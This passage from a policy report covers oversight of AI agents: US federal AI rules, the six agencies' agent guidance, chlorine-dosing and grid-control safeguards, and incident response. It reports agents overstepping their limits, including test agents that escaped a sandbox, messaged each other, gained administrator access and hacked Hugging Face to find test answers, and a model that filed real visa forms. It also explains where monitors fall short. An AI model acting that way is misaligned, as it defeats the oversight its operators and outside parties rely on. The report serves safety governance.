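Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, points out that the previous administration's memo required continuous monitoring, while M-25-21 lets agencies choose how often and how deeply to reassess a system. A yearly review would be little use for an agent like this one, because an administrator changed the group's rights less than three weeks after the agent saved its note about them. M-25-21 also calls for traceability only "where possible". M-26-14 sets firmer logging duties, and NARA's guidance helps agencies identify which logs are federal records.

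An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply, with two exceptions. One is for pilots that are limited in scale and duration and that the chief AI officer has certified, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The memo doesn't define "limited", and a pilot agent with real permissions can do as much damage with one action as an agent in full service.

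The chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing, on the grounds that following it would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary of it and certify each year that it is still valid.

### How agencies met the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes mixed results among the 28 agencies FedScoop contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. NASA told reporters that its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols and independent review as incomplete. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security,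 Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither responded nor published updated inventories.

Some agencies reclassified their systems. The Department of Energy, for example, changed two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from all seven practices. Staff can use Copilot Studio, a Microsoft tool for building agents, to make one agent that answers questions about the canteen and another that changes records, so one label for the whole tool is unlikely to suit both.

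The government's personnel office, OPM, has also read the high-impact category narrowly. It advised in August that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, so OPM's reading makes sense only if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision.

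Each of these classifications may be right. But an agency that can reclassify a system has little reason to seek a waiver, and FedScoop found almost no waivers in use. Outside reviewers would therefore learn more from an agency's written reasons for calling a system low-impact than from waivers. Agencies must publish a summary of those reasons when the system is on the list of those presumed high-impact.

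### What vendors must supply, and what NIST has planned

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, sets conditions for buying large language models. It implements a presidential order that these models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate either principle. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Their contracts must allow termination if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

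An agency may also ask for the vendor's standing instructions to the model and any filters a reseller has added. These would help whoever supervises an agent, since hidden instructions can change what it does. But M-26-04 doesn't mention agents, tool permissions or logs, so an agency has to negotiate access to logs and notice of incidents separately. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, ideally before extending them.

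Security rules for agents are at an earlier stage. NIST is planning "overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together. NIST had aimed to release the first public draft of any overlay in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) offered only an annotated outline, for predictive AI, and still described both agent overlays as proposed. Organisations will be free to adopt as much or as little of the finished overlays as they like.

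Federal agencies therefore seem to have no binding rule written specifically for agents. They have to apply general rules on AI, security and records to systems that can act on their own.

### Advice from six cybersecurity agencies

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with CISA, the NSA, and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It is voluntary. It divides the risks into five groups and illustrates each with a hypothetical case:

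- **Privilege:** A purchasing agent has broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one of its minor tools gets the same access, and the logs look normal.
- **Design and configuration:** A customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up, so an attacker can go on using an approval that should have lapsed.
- **Behaviour:** A user asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The agent deletes them, although the user had no authority to ask.
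- **Structure:** Agents pass vague tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded, and then accept each other's invented results as fact.
- **Accountability:** Several agents jointly approve a payment, and nobody can work out which of them caused a mistake.

Ortiz's case belongs partly to the second group, because the helpdesk agent relied on an old finding about HB-Team instead of checking the group's current rights.

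The guidance recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity and that systems reject any agent missing from a trusted register. Agents should have only the privileges their task requires, get short-lived credentials for privileged actions, and be unable to change their own permissions. System designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Logs should cover tool calls, memory and changes in privileges, and agents should not be able to write to them. Organisations should start an agent with little access, extend it only as continuing evaluation supports this, and be ready to reduce it again.

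The six agencies' bluntest advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out most high-impact uses, which M-25-21 allows under conditions. For repetitive work, the agencies also suggest considering whether the organisation could simplify or drop the process instead. Their advice doesn't bind federal officials, who still have reason to take it seriously because two of the agencies, CISA and the NSA, are American.

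The document contains more than 100 recommendations but does not rank them by priority or include measurements of how well they work. An agency with a small security team needs a shorter procedure.

### A procedure for the helpdesk agent

1. **Register the agent.** Record its identity, model version, tools and purpose, and block any agent that isn't in the register. The yearly inventory under M-25-21 lists uses of AI, so a single entry could cover dozens of agents.
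2. **Assign an owner.** This person needs the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone, and should also be the one who signs for the risk.
3. **Set permissions.** Start from none. The helpdesk agent has to add people to groups, but it never has to change what a group can do.
4. **Sort actions by harm and reversibility.** The agency should consider the consequences as well as the setting. It can remove Ortiz's access in seconds, but it can't make her forget a record she has read.
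5. **Decide which actions need approval.** Show the approver the exact rights that will change, not the agent's description of them.
6. **Set automatic restrictions.** For example, the agent could lose its power to grant access after three denied requests in a row or an unusual burst of changes.
7. **Rehearse shutdown.** Stop the agent during working hours, time how long it takes, and check that people can handle the waiting tickets. The directory agent's permission lasts ten minutes, so it could go on working after the helpdesk agent stops unless the shutdown also cancels its credentials.

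The fourth, fifth and sixth steps might produce these controls:

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the agency undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a group's rights | Small | Nothing to undo | Allow and log |
| Grant temporary access to ordinary documents | Small | Access yes, what someone has read no | Allow after the manager approves, if the rights match the ticket; end access automatically |
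| Grant read access to claimants' records | Loss of privacy | Access yes, what someone has read no | Manager approves the exact rights; a second agent checks the request against policy |
| Grant the right to edit bank details | Stolen or misdirected payments | Perhaps not, once money has moved | Manager and a central reviewer both approve; issue a credential for this change only |
| Remove an employee's access | Interrupted work | Usually, within minutes | Allow for confirmed leavers; a person approves removals in bulk |
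| Create an administrator, change its own permissions or delete logs | Loss of control over the system | Often not | Give the agent no means to do it |

For the last row, the six agencies would hold a request to delete logs until a person had reviewed it. The helpdesk agent never needs to delete logs, so a complete ban is simpler and prevents a tired reviewer from approving a deletion by mistake.

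### Five hundred approvals a day

Managers like Reid know whether an employee needs access, but not what each directory group allows. Suppose the agency adds a central reviewer who must approve every change, and the agent handles 500 requests a day. At two minutes each, the reviews would take nearly 17 hours, which would require three people working seven-hour days. One person would have about 50 seconds per request, barely enough to open the directory and look up a group.

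Evidence from medicine suggests that people who see constant prompts dismiss most of them. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so those figures don't measure mistakes. But if 495 of the day's 500 requests are fine, the reviewer learns the same habit of clicking through. Giving reviewers more time may not be enough either. In the log-tampering study by Dai and colleagues, panels of three people flagged only 37% of altered records. Neither study tested people who approve an agent's actions all day, so the error rate at a helpdesk could be higher or lower.

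Some agencies doubt that they can staff such reviews. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, who believes the government no longer has the resources. He would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a well-protected network. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping people involved. Rojas's view is one official's opinion, but the number of reviewers needed supports it if the alternative is for a person to approve everything.

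Approving everything isn't the only way to keep people involved. The six agencies suggest that several agents could approve moderate-risk actions together, with a person added for high-risk ones. They also suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and automatic cuts in permissions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. Here is how the same 500 requests might look, with invented but plausible proportions:

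| Requests | Number per day | Check | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 400 | Software compares the group's rights with the ticket | None |
| Moderate risk | 80 | The same comparison, then a second agent, which refers 8 to a person | 80 minutes |
| High risk | 20 | A person approves each one | 200 minutes |
| Random sample of the 472 that no reviewer saw | 24 | A person reviews the change afterwards | 120 minutes |

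Reviewing the sample would take 400 minutes in total, so one reviewer could finish in a day and spend ten minutes on each approval instead of two. This review may be the only way to find errors that both automatic checks miss.

The simplest check would probably have caught Ortiz's problem. Ordinary software can look up the rights that HB-Team carries, compare them with the read-only access the ticket requests, and stop if they exceed it. A second agent might have read note 88 and made the same mistake as the first, especially if both ran on the same model. Agencies should therefore use fixed rules wherever they can state the limit exactly, and save second agents for questions of judgement, such as whether the stated reason for a request is plausible.

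Human approval is also unsuitable when waiting for it would cause harm. OMB gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately. An agency using one doesn't have to require approval, but it must still decide how to supervise the mechanism and who is accountable for it.

### Australia's addendum on agents

In 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency added eight statements on agents to the technical standard for the government's own use of AI. They cover topics from governance and memory to testing and monitoring, and call for kill switches, a way to restore the last safe state, and secure retirement of agents no longer in use. The agency describes the additions as best-practice guidance, so they are closer to the six agencies' advice than to M-25-21.

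Two of the statements closely fit Ortiz's case. One is that agencies should define where an agent's memories come from and how long it keeps them, which could have removed note 88 before it caused harm. The other is that agencies should monitor changes in an agent's surroundings, including authorisations. Such monitoring could have alerted someone when HB-Team gained its new right. M-25-21 requires monitoring for changes in context only for high-impact uses, and it has no rule on memory.

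The addendum's main example of oversight is a "human-on-the-loop" arrangement, in which the system runs by itself while people watch and intervene when necessary. This avoids the 17 hours of approvals, but the directory agent changed Ortiz's access three seconds after it started, too quickly for an observer to stop it. Watching works for actions the agency can undo or tasks long enough to interrupt. For other actions, agencies can use the approval points that the addendum also recommends.

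The addendum relies on "auditable reasoning logs" to support human review. A model's written reasoning can omit what influenced the model, so a reviewer would also need records of its tool calls and their effects.

### Pressure to move quickly

Federal officials are advised to go slowly but also instructed to speed up. M-25-21 directs agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back adoption. When it came out, the federal chief information officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025). In June 2026, about a month after the NSA co-signed the cautious guidance, a presidential memo directed national security agencies to move faster on AI (DiMolfetta, 2026).

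The case for deploying agents quickly is reasonable. A slow helpdesk keeps staff from their work, people also make errors with access rights, and an agency that never deploys an agent learns little about supervising one. M-25-21 directs agencies to keep precautions in proportion to the risk, which is compatible with quick adoption for low-risk tasks.

Agencies need the same people to adopt agents and to supervise them. Langevin warns that smaller agencies may lack the staff to build their own review processes. The problem predates the current policy. She cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI rules. An agency short of reviewers will be tempted to call an agent low-impact, or to give a human reviewer only seven seconds for each decision. It would do better to limit the agent's permissions to what its staff can supervise. The helpdesk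 agent could start with ordinary documents. It could gain access to claimants' records once the daily samples show that it grants the right access and the agency has someone to review the harder requests.

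## Limiting and supervising agents in critical infrastructure

Computers that run water, gas and power systems act on physical equipment, sometimes with effects that can't be undone. The benefits agency could revoke Maria Ortiz's access to bank details in seconds, but a waterworks can't recover water that people have already drunk. Some controls that suit a helpdesk agent are too slow for these systems, and others could cause harm.

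When a high-voltage power line develops a fault, protective equipment has to disconnect the line within a fraction of a second. That is too fast for a person to approve the action, and usually too fast for a language model to respond. Industrial controllers also tend to be old, since they can stay in service for twenty years or more, and many can't record who changed a setting.

Switching things off is also riskier in critical infrastructure. Stopping a chlorine pump can send untreated water towards people's taps, whereas stopping a helpdesk agent leaves a queue of tickets, so operators need a way to stop an agent while keeping the plant running. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent that reads six counts of network traffic and then decides whether to reboot a live industrial process. The counts may reveal an attack, but whether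 a reboot is safe depends on what the process is doing at that moment.

### Advice from CISA and its partners

The main official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. It is voluntary and covers machine learning, language models and agents.

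The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI system no permanent way back in. Predictive models typically work close to the equipment, for example to spot early signs of a failing pump, while language models typically work in the business network on exported data. An attacker who takes over a language model there has no direct route to the pumps. This separation is worth protecting. In a laboratory test described in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026), AI models that started from a break-in at the network's edge reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

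Under the principles, people remain responsible for physical safety, and language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies would also limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

For monitoring, CISA and its partners want operators to list every AI component and whatever depends on it, log inputs and outputs, and define the range of safe behaviour. They want the AI system to have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of staff and ordinary machines. They also want operators to compare the number of false alarms from the system with the number of real faults, since false alarms distract people and can cause needless shutdowns.

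The plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before they make that switch. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass the AI.

Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so operators can acquire AI without choosing to. The agencies therefore advise operators to require vendors to disclose AI features, say where the models run, and report any finding that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. They also advise operators to keep control over whether AI features are on, and to ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection.

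This is sound engineering advice, but the principles include no measurements of how well any of it works. According to the principles, current AI standards mostly suit office computing, and tools for explaining a model's decisions may not be adequate for industrial use.

### Binding rules for electricity and water

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding security standards for the power grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standards sort control systems into high, medium and low impact by the risk they pose to the grid.

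NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires utilities to log successful logins, failed access attempts and malicious code on high- and medium-impact systems, where the equipment can do so. Utilities must keep the logs from high-impact systems and medium-impact control centres for at least 90 days, where technically feasible, and review a summary or sample of the high-impact logs at least every 15 days. If an agent logged in successfully and then opened the wrong circuit breaker, the required log might contain only the login.

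A newer standard comes closer to covering agents. FERC had found that the older rules covered the edge of the control network, and that anyone already inside, including vendors, was largely trusted. An agent is also a trusted insider. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) approved a requirement to monitor traffic inside the network, keep the data associated with anomalies, and protect that data from deletion or alteration. But a wrong command sent in the usual format from the usual machine may not look anomalous, in which case the utility wouldn't have to keep the data. The approval took effect on 2 September 2025, with a separate plan for when utilities must comply.

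CIP-007-6 will remain in force for a while. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval* lists it among the standards to be retired, but the eleven revised standards do not take effect until 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The revision mainly helps utilities run several virtual computers on shared hardware. A wider review is under way, and Buchanan's *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (2026) includes AI among the risks the review was to consider. According to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), the present standards are largely based on technology from two decades ago, and NERC may move towards rules that set objectives instead of prescribing methods.

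Two gaps matter for agents in the meantime. First, Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can update the model behind an AI tool without changing anything in the software baseline that utilities must track. The tool's behaviour could therefore change without a review. Second, a growing share of grid equipment lies outside the medium- and high-impact rules, according to a NERC official quoted by the American Public Power Association. FERC (2026) has narrowed this second gap by approving stronger protections for low-impact systems.

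The most useful American rules for water predate modern AI. Plants that treat surface water for more than 3,300 people must continuously measure the disinfectant in the water they send out, and the level may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. An investigator can compare those measurements with an agent's log. New York's utility regulator has also begun to ask about AI directly. On 17 September 2026 it gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

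### Four levels of autonomy

CISA and its partners distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. Plant managers need finer distinctions. A post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, describes a phased path from decision support to limited automation. The table divides that path into four levels, each of which also requires everything in the rows above it.

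| Level | Logs | Alarms | Independent safeguards | Evidence needed before the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads data only | Data received, output, model version | Data stops arriving or is out of date | One-way link out of the control network | Accurate forecasts in every season and on recordings of past faults |
| 2. Advises an operator | Each recommendation, what the operator saw and what they did | Sensors disagree with each other or with the agent's forecast | The operator enters changes by hand; the controller rejects values outside a safe range | Operators catch bad recommendations planted as a test; good advice in rare conditions |
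| 3. Acts after approval | The exact command approved, the command received and its physical effect | The command differs from the approval, or has no effect | A gateway that passes only listed commands; emergency shutdown on a separate network | Tests on real controllers outside the plant, including lost connections and false readings |
| 4. Acts alone within fixed limits | The limits in force, and every handover to or from ordinary control | The agent nears a limit or keeps reversing itself | Limits on how far and how fast settings can change; automatic return to ordinary control | Fresh tests after every model update, to stay at this level |

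The step from level 2 to level 3 is the largest for security because the agent now needs a connection into the control network, even though a person still approves every change. An attacker who hijacks an advisory agent can only mislead the operator, who may notice. At level 3 the attacker might also be able to send commands, so the gateway has to check each command against the approval without relying on the agent.

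Managers can easily overestimate how much evidence they have about an agent's reliability. An agent that makes a recommendation every 15 minutes makes about 35,000 a year, but most of them concern calm weather and ordinary water conditions. If a plant has eight severe storms a year and the agent handles all eight well, its true failure rate in storms could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Managers should therefore count unusual events rather than recommendations, and use recordings and simulations to test the agent on more of them.

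Some people think level 4 should never be allowed. Another Energy Central post argues that an agent built on a language model should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid, because nobody can fully audit the model or be sure that a fault in it has been fixed. That is a good reason not to rely on the model for safety, but it is a weaker objection where separate equipment can contain any mistake, as it often can when the agent adjusts a single quantity. Mistakes on a power grid are harder to contain, because several switching operations can together cause an overload even when each is within limits.

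### A chlorine agent at a water plant

Suppose a plant treats 1,000 cubic metres of river water an hour. It adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or 2 kilograms an hour. Impurities use up 0.8 milligrams per litre, so the water leaves with a residual (the chlorine remaining) of 1.2 milligrams per litre. Every 15 minutes, an agent at level 2 reads the flow, temperature and residual and recommends a dose, which an operator enters by hand.

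These safeguards work whether or not the agent does (the settings are illustrative):

| Safeguard | What it does | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing controller | Rejects any dose below 1 or above 3 mg per litre | A wrong dose inside that range |
| Small chlorine pump | Can't deliver more than 3.5 kg an hour, even if the controller fails | An overdose at low flow: at 500 cubic metres an hour, 3.5 kg is 7 mg per litre |
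| Second chlorine sensor, with its own power and wiring | Stops the pump and closes the plant's outlet if the residual exceeds 4 mg per litre | Too little chlorine |
| Low-chlorine alarm on the second sensor | Sounds below 0.5 mg per litre | Harm if nobody responds |

Closing the outlet is safe only for a limited time. If the town has four hours of treated water in storage, the operator has four hours to fix the problem or find another supply.

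The controller's limits protect against too much chlorine better than too little. On an ordinary day, the highest permitted dose leaves a residual of 2.2 milligrams per litre, which is harmless for a short time. The lowest leaves 0.2, the American minimum. After a storm, dirtier water might use up 1.5 milligrams per litre, and the lowest permitted dose would then leave no chlorine, a case the low-chlorine alarm covers.

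At two in the morning, dirt on the main sensor makes it read 0.4 instead of 1.2. The agent recommends raising the dose to 2.8, which the controller would accept. But the agent had earlier forecast a residual of 1.2, and a simple program compares its forecasts with the sensor's readings. When the two differ by more than 0.3 for five minutes, the program sounds an alarm and withholds further recommendations.

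The alarm doesn't show which of them is wrong, because the river could have changed in a way the agent missed. The operator checks the second sensor and tests a sample by hand. Both give a reading of 1.2, so the main sensor is at fault. The operator switches to manual control, keeps the dose at 2 milligrams and tests the water every half hour until a technician has cleaned the sensor. Without those tests, holding the old dose would be safe only as long as the river stayed the same.

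The opposite fault would be more dangerous, though the same comparison would catch it. If the main sensor read 2.2, the agent would recommend cutting the dose to 1, and the true residual would fall to 0.2 while every reading on the agent's screen looked normal.

Afterwards, the log has to prove what each party knew and did:

- what both sensors and the hand tests showed, with times from one clock
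- which model version was running, what data it received, and what it forecast and recommended
- what the operator saw and entered, and when manual control began and ended
- which doses the controller accepted, and how much chlorine the pump delivered
- when each alarm sounded and who responded

If the chlorine store stands on a scale, its weight provides an independent check on the agent's log and the operator's memory. The store should lose 16 kilograms during an eight-hour shift at a dose of 2 milligrams per litre, and 22.4 kilograms at 2.8 milligrams per litre. The plant should record the scale readings separately from the agent's log. They would also support any report to a regulator.

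### How far agents were in use in 2026

Most of the uses utilities describe are at level 1 or 2, and many don't involve agents. According to Utility Dive, utilities already use machine learning to forecast demand and weather and to manage vegetation near power lines. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told the publication that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and detecting early signs of equipment trouble. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone images.

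Much of the published work on AI in grid control rooms describes possible uses or prototypes. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes how machine learning can give operators real-time recommendations. EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute, presents a concept for a tool that answers questions about alarms and grid data, in a section on whether AI can do this safely. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes a government-funded alarm assistant that runs on local machines.

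Vendors use more ambitious language. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* promotes "agentic" AI for the grid, but its main example is a system that correctly answers a question about which outages affect a particular power link. OATI also says its product keeps a person involved by design. Buyers should ask such vendors whether the product can send commands to equipment, and at which sites it does so.

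AI has worked at level 4 in some industrial settings, though these systems were not language-model agents. From 2016, Google used AI to recommend cooling settings for its data centres, and staff made the changes. By 2018 the system was adjusting the cooling directly, while a local control system checked each action against safety limits and operators could take over. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that an AI system had controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Both systems were narrow, each trained for one process with well-understood limits, so they don't show that a general-purpose agent would be safe at level 4.

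The lists that New York's utilities had to submit to their regulator by mid-November should give a fuller picture than interviews and product pages. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, believes that industry is adopting AI faster than it is monitoring its control systems (Lee, 2026, *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*). His company sells such monitoring, but the fact that the regulator had to ask utilities what they were using gives his view some support.

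### Operators who rarely run the plant by hand

Manual control is a useful fallback only if somebody can still do it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them the emergencies, which demand the most skill. The operator at the water plant had to doubt a sensor at two in the morning, after perhaps a year in which the agent's advice had always been right.

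In one survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, cites the survey, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The figure suggests that "return to manual control" is a weak plan for a week-long outage, but it doesn't show that AI is to blame, since a lack of staff would have the same effect.

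Research on pilots helps show what plant operators should practise. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual control had mostly held up, even when they seldom practised it. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Plant operators may differ, but the finding suggests that a drill omits the hardest part if everyone knows the agent is off and the sensors are working. Trainers should also falsify a reading to test whether operators notice.

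CISA and its partners recommend teaching staff to check AI output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. They also expect that involving people in decisions will keep them trained. That depends on how operators are involved, because clicking "accept" every 15 minutes teaches them very little. At least once a shift, the water plant could ask operators to write down the dose they would choose before they see the agent's recommendation. This takes a minute, gives them practice at calculating doses, and produces a record of how often the agent and an experienced person disagree.

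Full drills need more time than managers may expect. If a plant has 12 operators and one of them runs the plant by hand for one shift a month, each operator gets one turn a year. A weekly drill would give each about four.

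## Responding to an incident and reporting it

The water plant operator's routine for a bad chlorine reading was to switch to manual control, test a sample by hand and wait for a technician. Some of the practitioners NIST consulted in 2025 had no similar routine for AI and did not know what to do after finding an anomaly. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. The practices address training and testing first, then deployers. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI in general, including ordinary agents like the invoice agent.

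### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies define a control incident as a significant "uninstructed" action that breaches the explicit or implicit limits an operator has placed on an agent's task, or the safeguards that keep the agent under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A control near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

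The chlorine agent causes a control incident if it uses an engineer's password to adjust a reservoir that its operator put off limits, even if the water stays safe. An attempt that fails because the password has expired is a near-miss.

The definition of a control incident doesn't depend on intent, so an honest mistake could qualify. The helpdesk agent gave Maria Ortiz a right that nobody had approved, and whether this was a control incident depends mainly on whether it was "significant". The agencies leave further work on scoring for later and advise organisations to set their own severity scores, so two organisations could classify the same mistake differently.

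Real control incidents can look ordinary. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

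The table lists the ten practices and applies them to the chlorine agent.

| Stage | Practices | What the water company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational and staff readiness | Limit the agent to one dosing controller; name who can stop it; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure monitors | Sound an alarm if the agent contacts any other controller |
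| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Switch to manual dosing, cancel the agent's credentials and copy the logs |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Replace the exposed password and find out what else it opened |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Tell the town if its water may have been affected, then the regulator and the vendor |

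### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The tests ran in an isolated environment, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. Agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, most of this was done by an internal research model not meant for release, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

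The dates below come from that report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), except the time when Hugging Face cut off the attack.

| Date | Event | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages on a shared internal system and reached the internet | An OpenAI team observed both |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
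| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the shared system fail | OpenAI's responders found that someone had gained administrator access, took the system offline and saved its storage |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents reached the internet again | Nobody recognised the escape |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut it off on 13 July |
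| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It did not know which model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Agents used OpenAI accounts in unusual ways | A security tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
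| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | |

Accounts of the incident give different dates, mostly because they count from different events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the attack from 9 July, when Hugging Face recorded the first action, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's working systems from 11 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the rebuilding of the shared system to 8 July, but the technical report has the rebuilt system online on 6 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week later, which fits if the week is counted from the end of the attack on 13 July. Attribution therefore took seven days from the end of the attack and about one day from OpenAI's alert.

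OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7–13 July, so the account of the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI has little reason to invent warnings that it missed, but outsiders can't tell whether there were others.

### Deciding whether to stop

Triage means deciding how serious an alert is and who should handle it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced the network scan to a test and also found that agents were using the shared system as a message board. They may have found the alert easy to explain because hacking is expected during a hacking test. It would have been better to check whether the activity stayed within the test's limits.

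OpenAI staff had therefore seen the message board twice by 5 July, but the leaders who handled that day's incident did not recognize its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Part of the difficulty was that no single team's job covered the events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security problem, and later as the work of models that resorted to forbidden strategies on hard tasks.

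Slow containment can do as much harm as a missed alert. On 19 July the security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and created a new administrator account. One agent also solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

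OpenAI has since set much shorter time limits for responding to alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 19 July, this rule would have stopped the tests by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. On 27 June, it would probably have stopped them two weeks before the breach, because the responders had already established that the activity was real.

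The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible when a mistake could harm outsiders. It only works if severe alerts are rare, because a team that must pause work several times a day for false alarms will soon look for reasons to dismiss every alert as false.

### Evidence and attribution

Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack's timeline and list the stolen credentials from a log of more than 17,000 events, finishing in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Organisations that expect to analyse attacks should choose and test such a model beforehand, or apply early for trusted access to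 a hosted one.

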